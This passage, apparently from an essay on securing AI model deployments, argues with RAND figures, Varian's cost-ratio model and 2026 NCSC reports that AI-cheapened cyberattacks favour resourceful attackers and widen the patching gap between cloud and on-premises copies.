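if every attempt cost as much as AISI's median run. RAND's example price for a single flaw in the Chrome browser is $500,000. A group that once had to choose one target carefully could now try all of them, and its risk to the developer moves from that of the weakest site toward the formula for many separate attempts. There are limits to this. Thirty sites at one host have much the same defenses, so the second attempt teaches the attacker little, and 300 noisy attempts would alert any competent security team. Separate hosts and customers' buildings offer more variety.

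Cheaper attacks probably make less difference to the most capable states. RAND notes that these states already reuse tools and vulnerabilities across many operations, so one more attack costs them far less than it would on its own. Criminals and industrial spies who have skill and patience but no large staff gain the most, and they are among the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

Varian's paper has a short model of this contest as well. The defender compares the cost of a unit of effort with the value of keeping the system safe, and the attacker compares the cost of a unit of attack with the value of breaking it. Whoever has the lower ratio of cost to value wins the contest of effort. If it's the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If it's the attacker, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps pushing. With invented numbers:

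| Situation | Defender's ratio | Attacker's ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1% | 5% | Attacker gives up |
| AI makes attacks ten times cheaper | 1% | 0.5% | Attacker keeps pushing |
| AI makes defense ten times cheaper too | 0.1% | 0.5% | Attacker gives up |

The evidence from 2026 fits the second row somewhat better than the third. In September Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At that time nobody had seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap models and exploiting familiar weaknesses, mostly at organizations that had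 neglected basic security.

Large hosts are in a better position than most of those victims. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Each published fix also shows attackers the flaw in machines that haven't installed it yet, and air-gapped servers are likely to get it late. If AI keeps finding flaws at this rate, the copies on customers' premises could fall further behind those in the large clouds. A developer that serves both would then have a wider gap between its best-protected copy and its worst.
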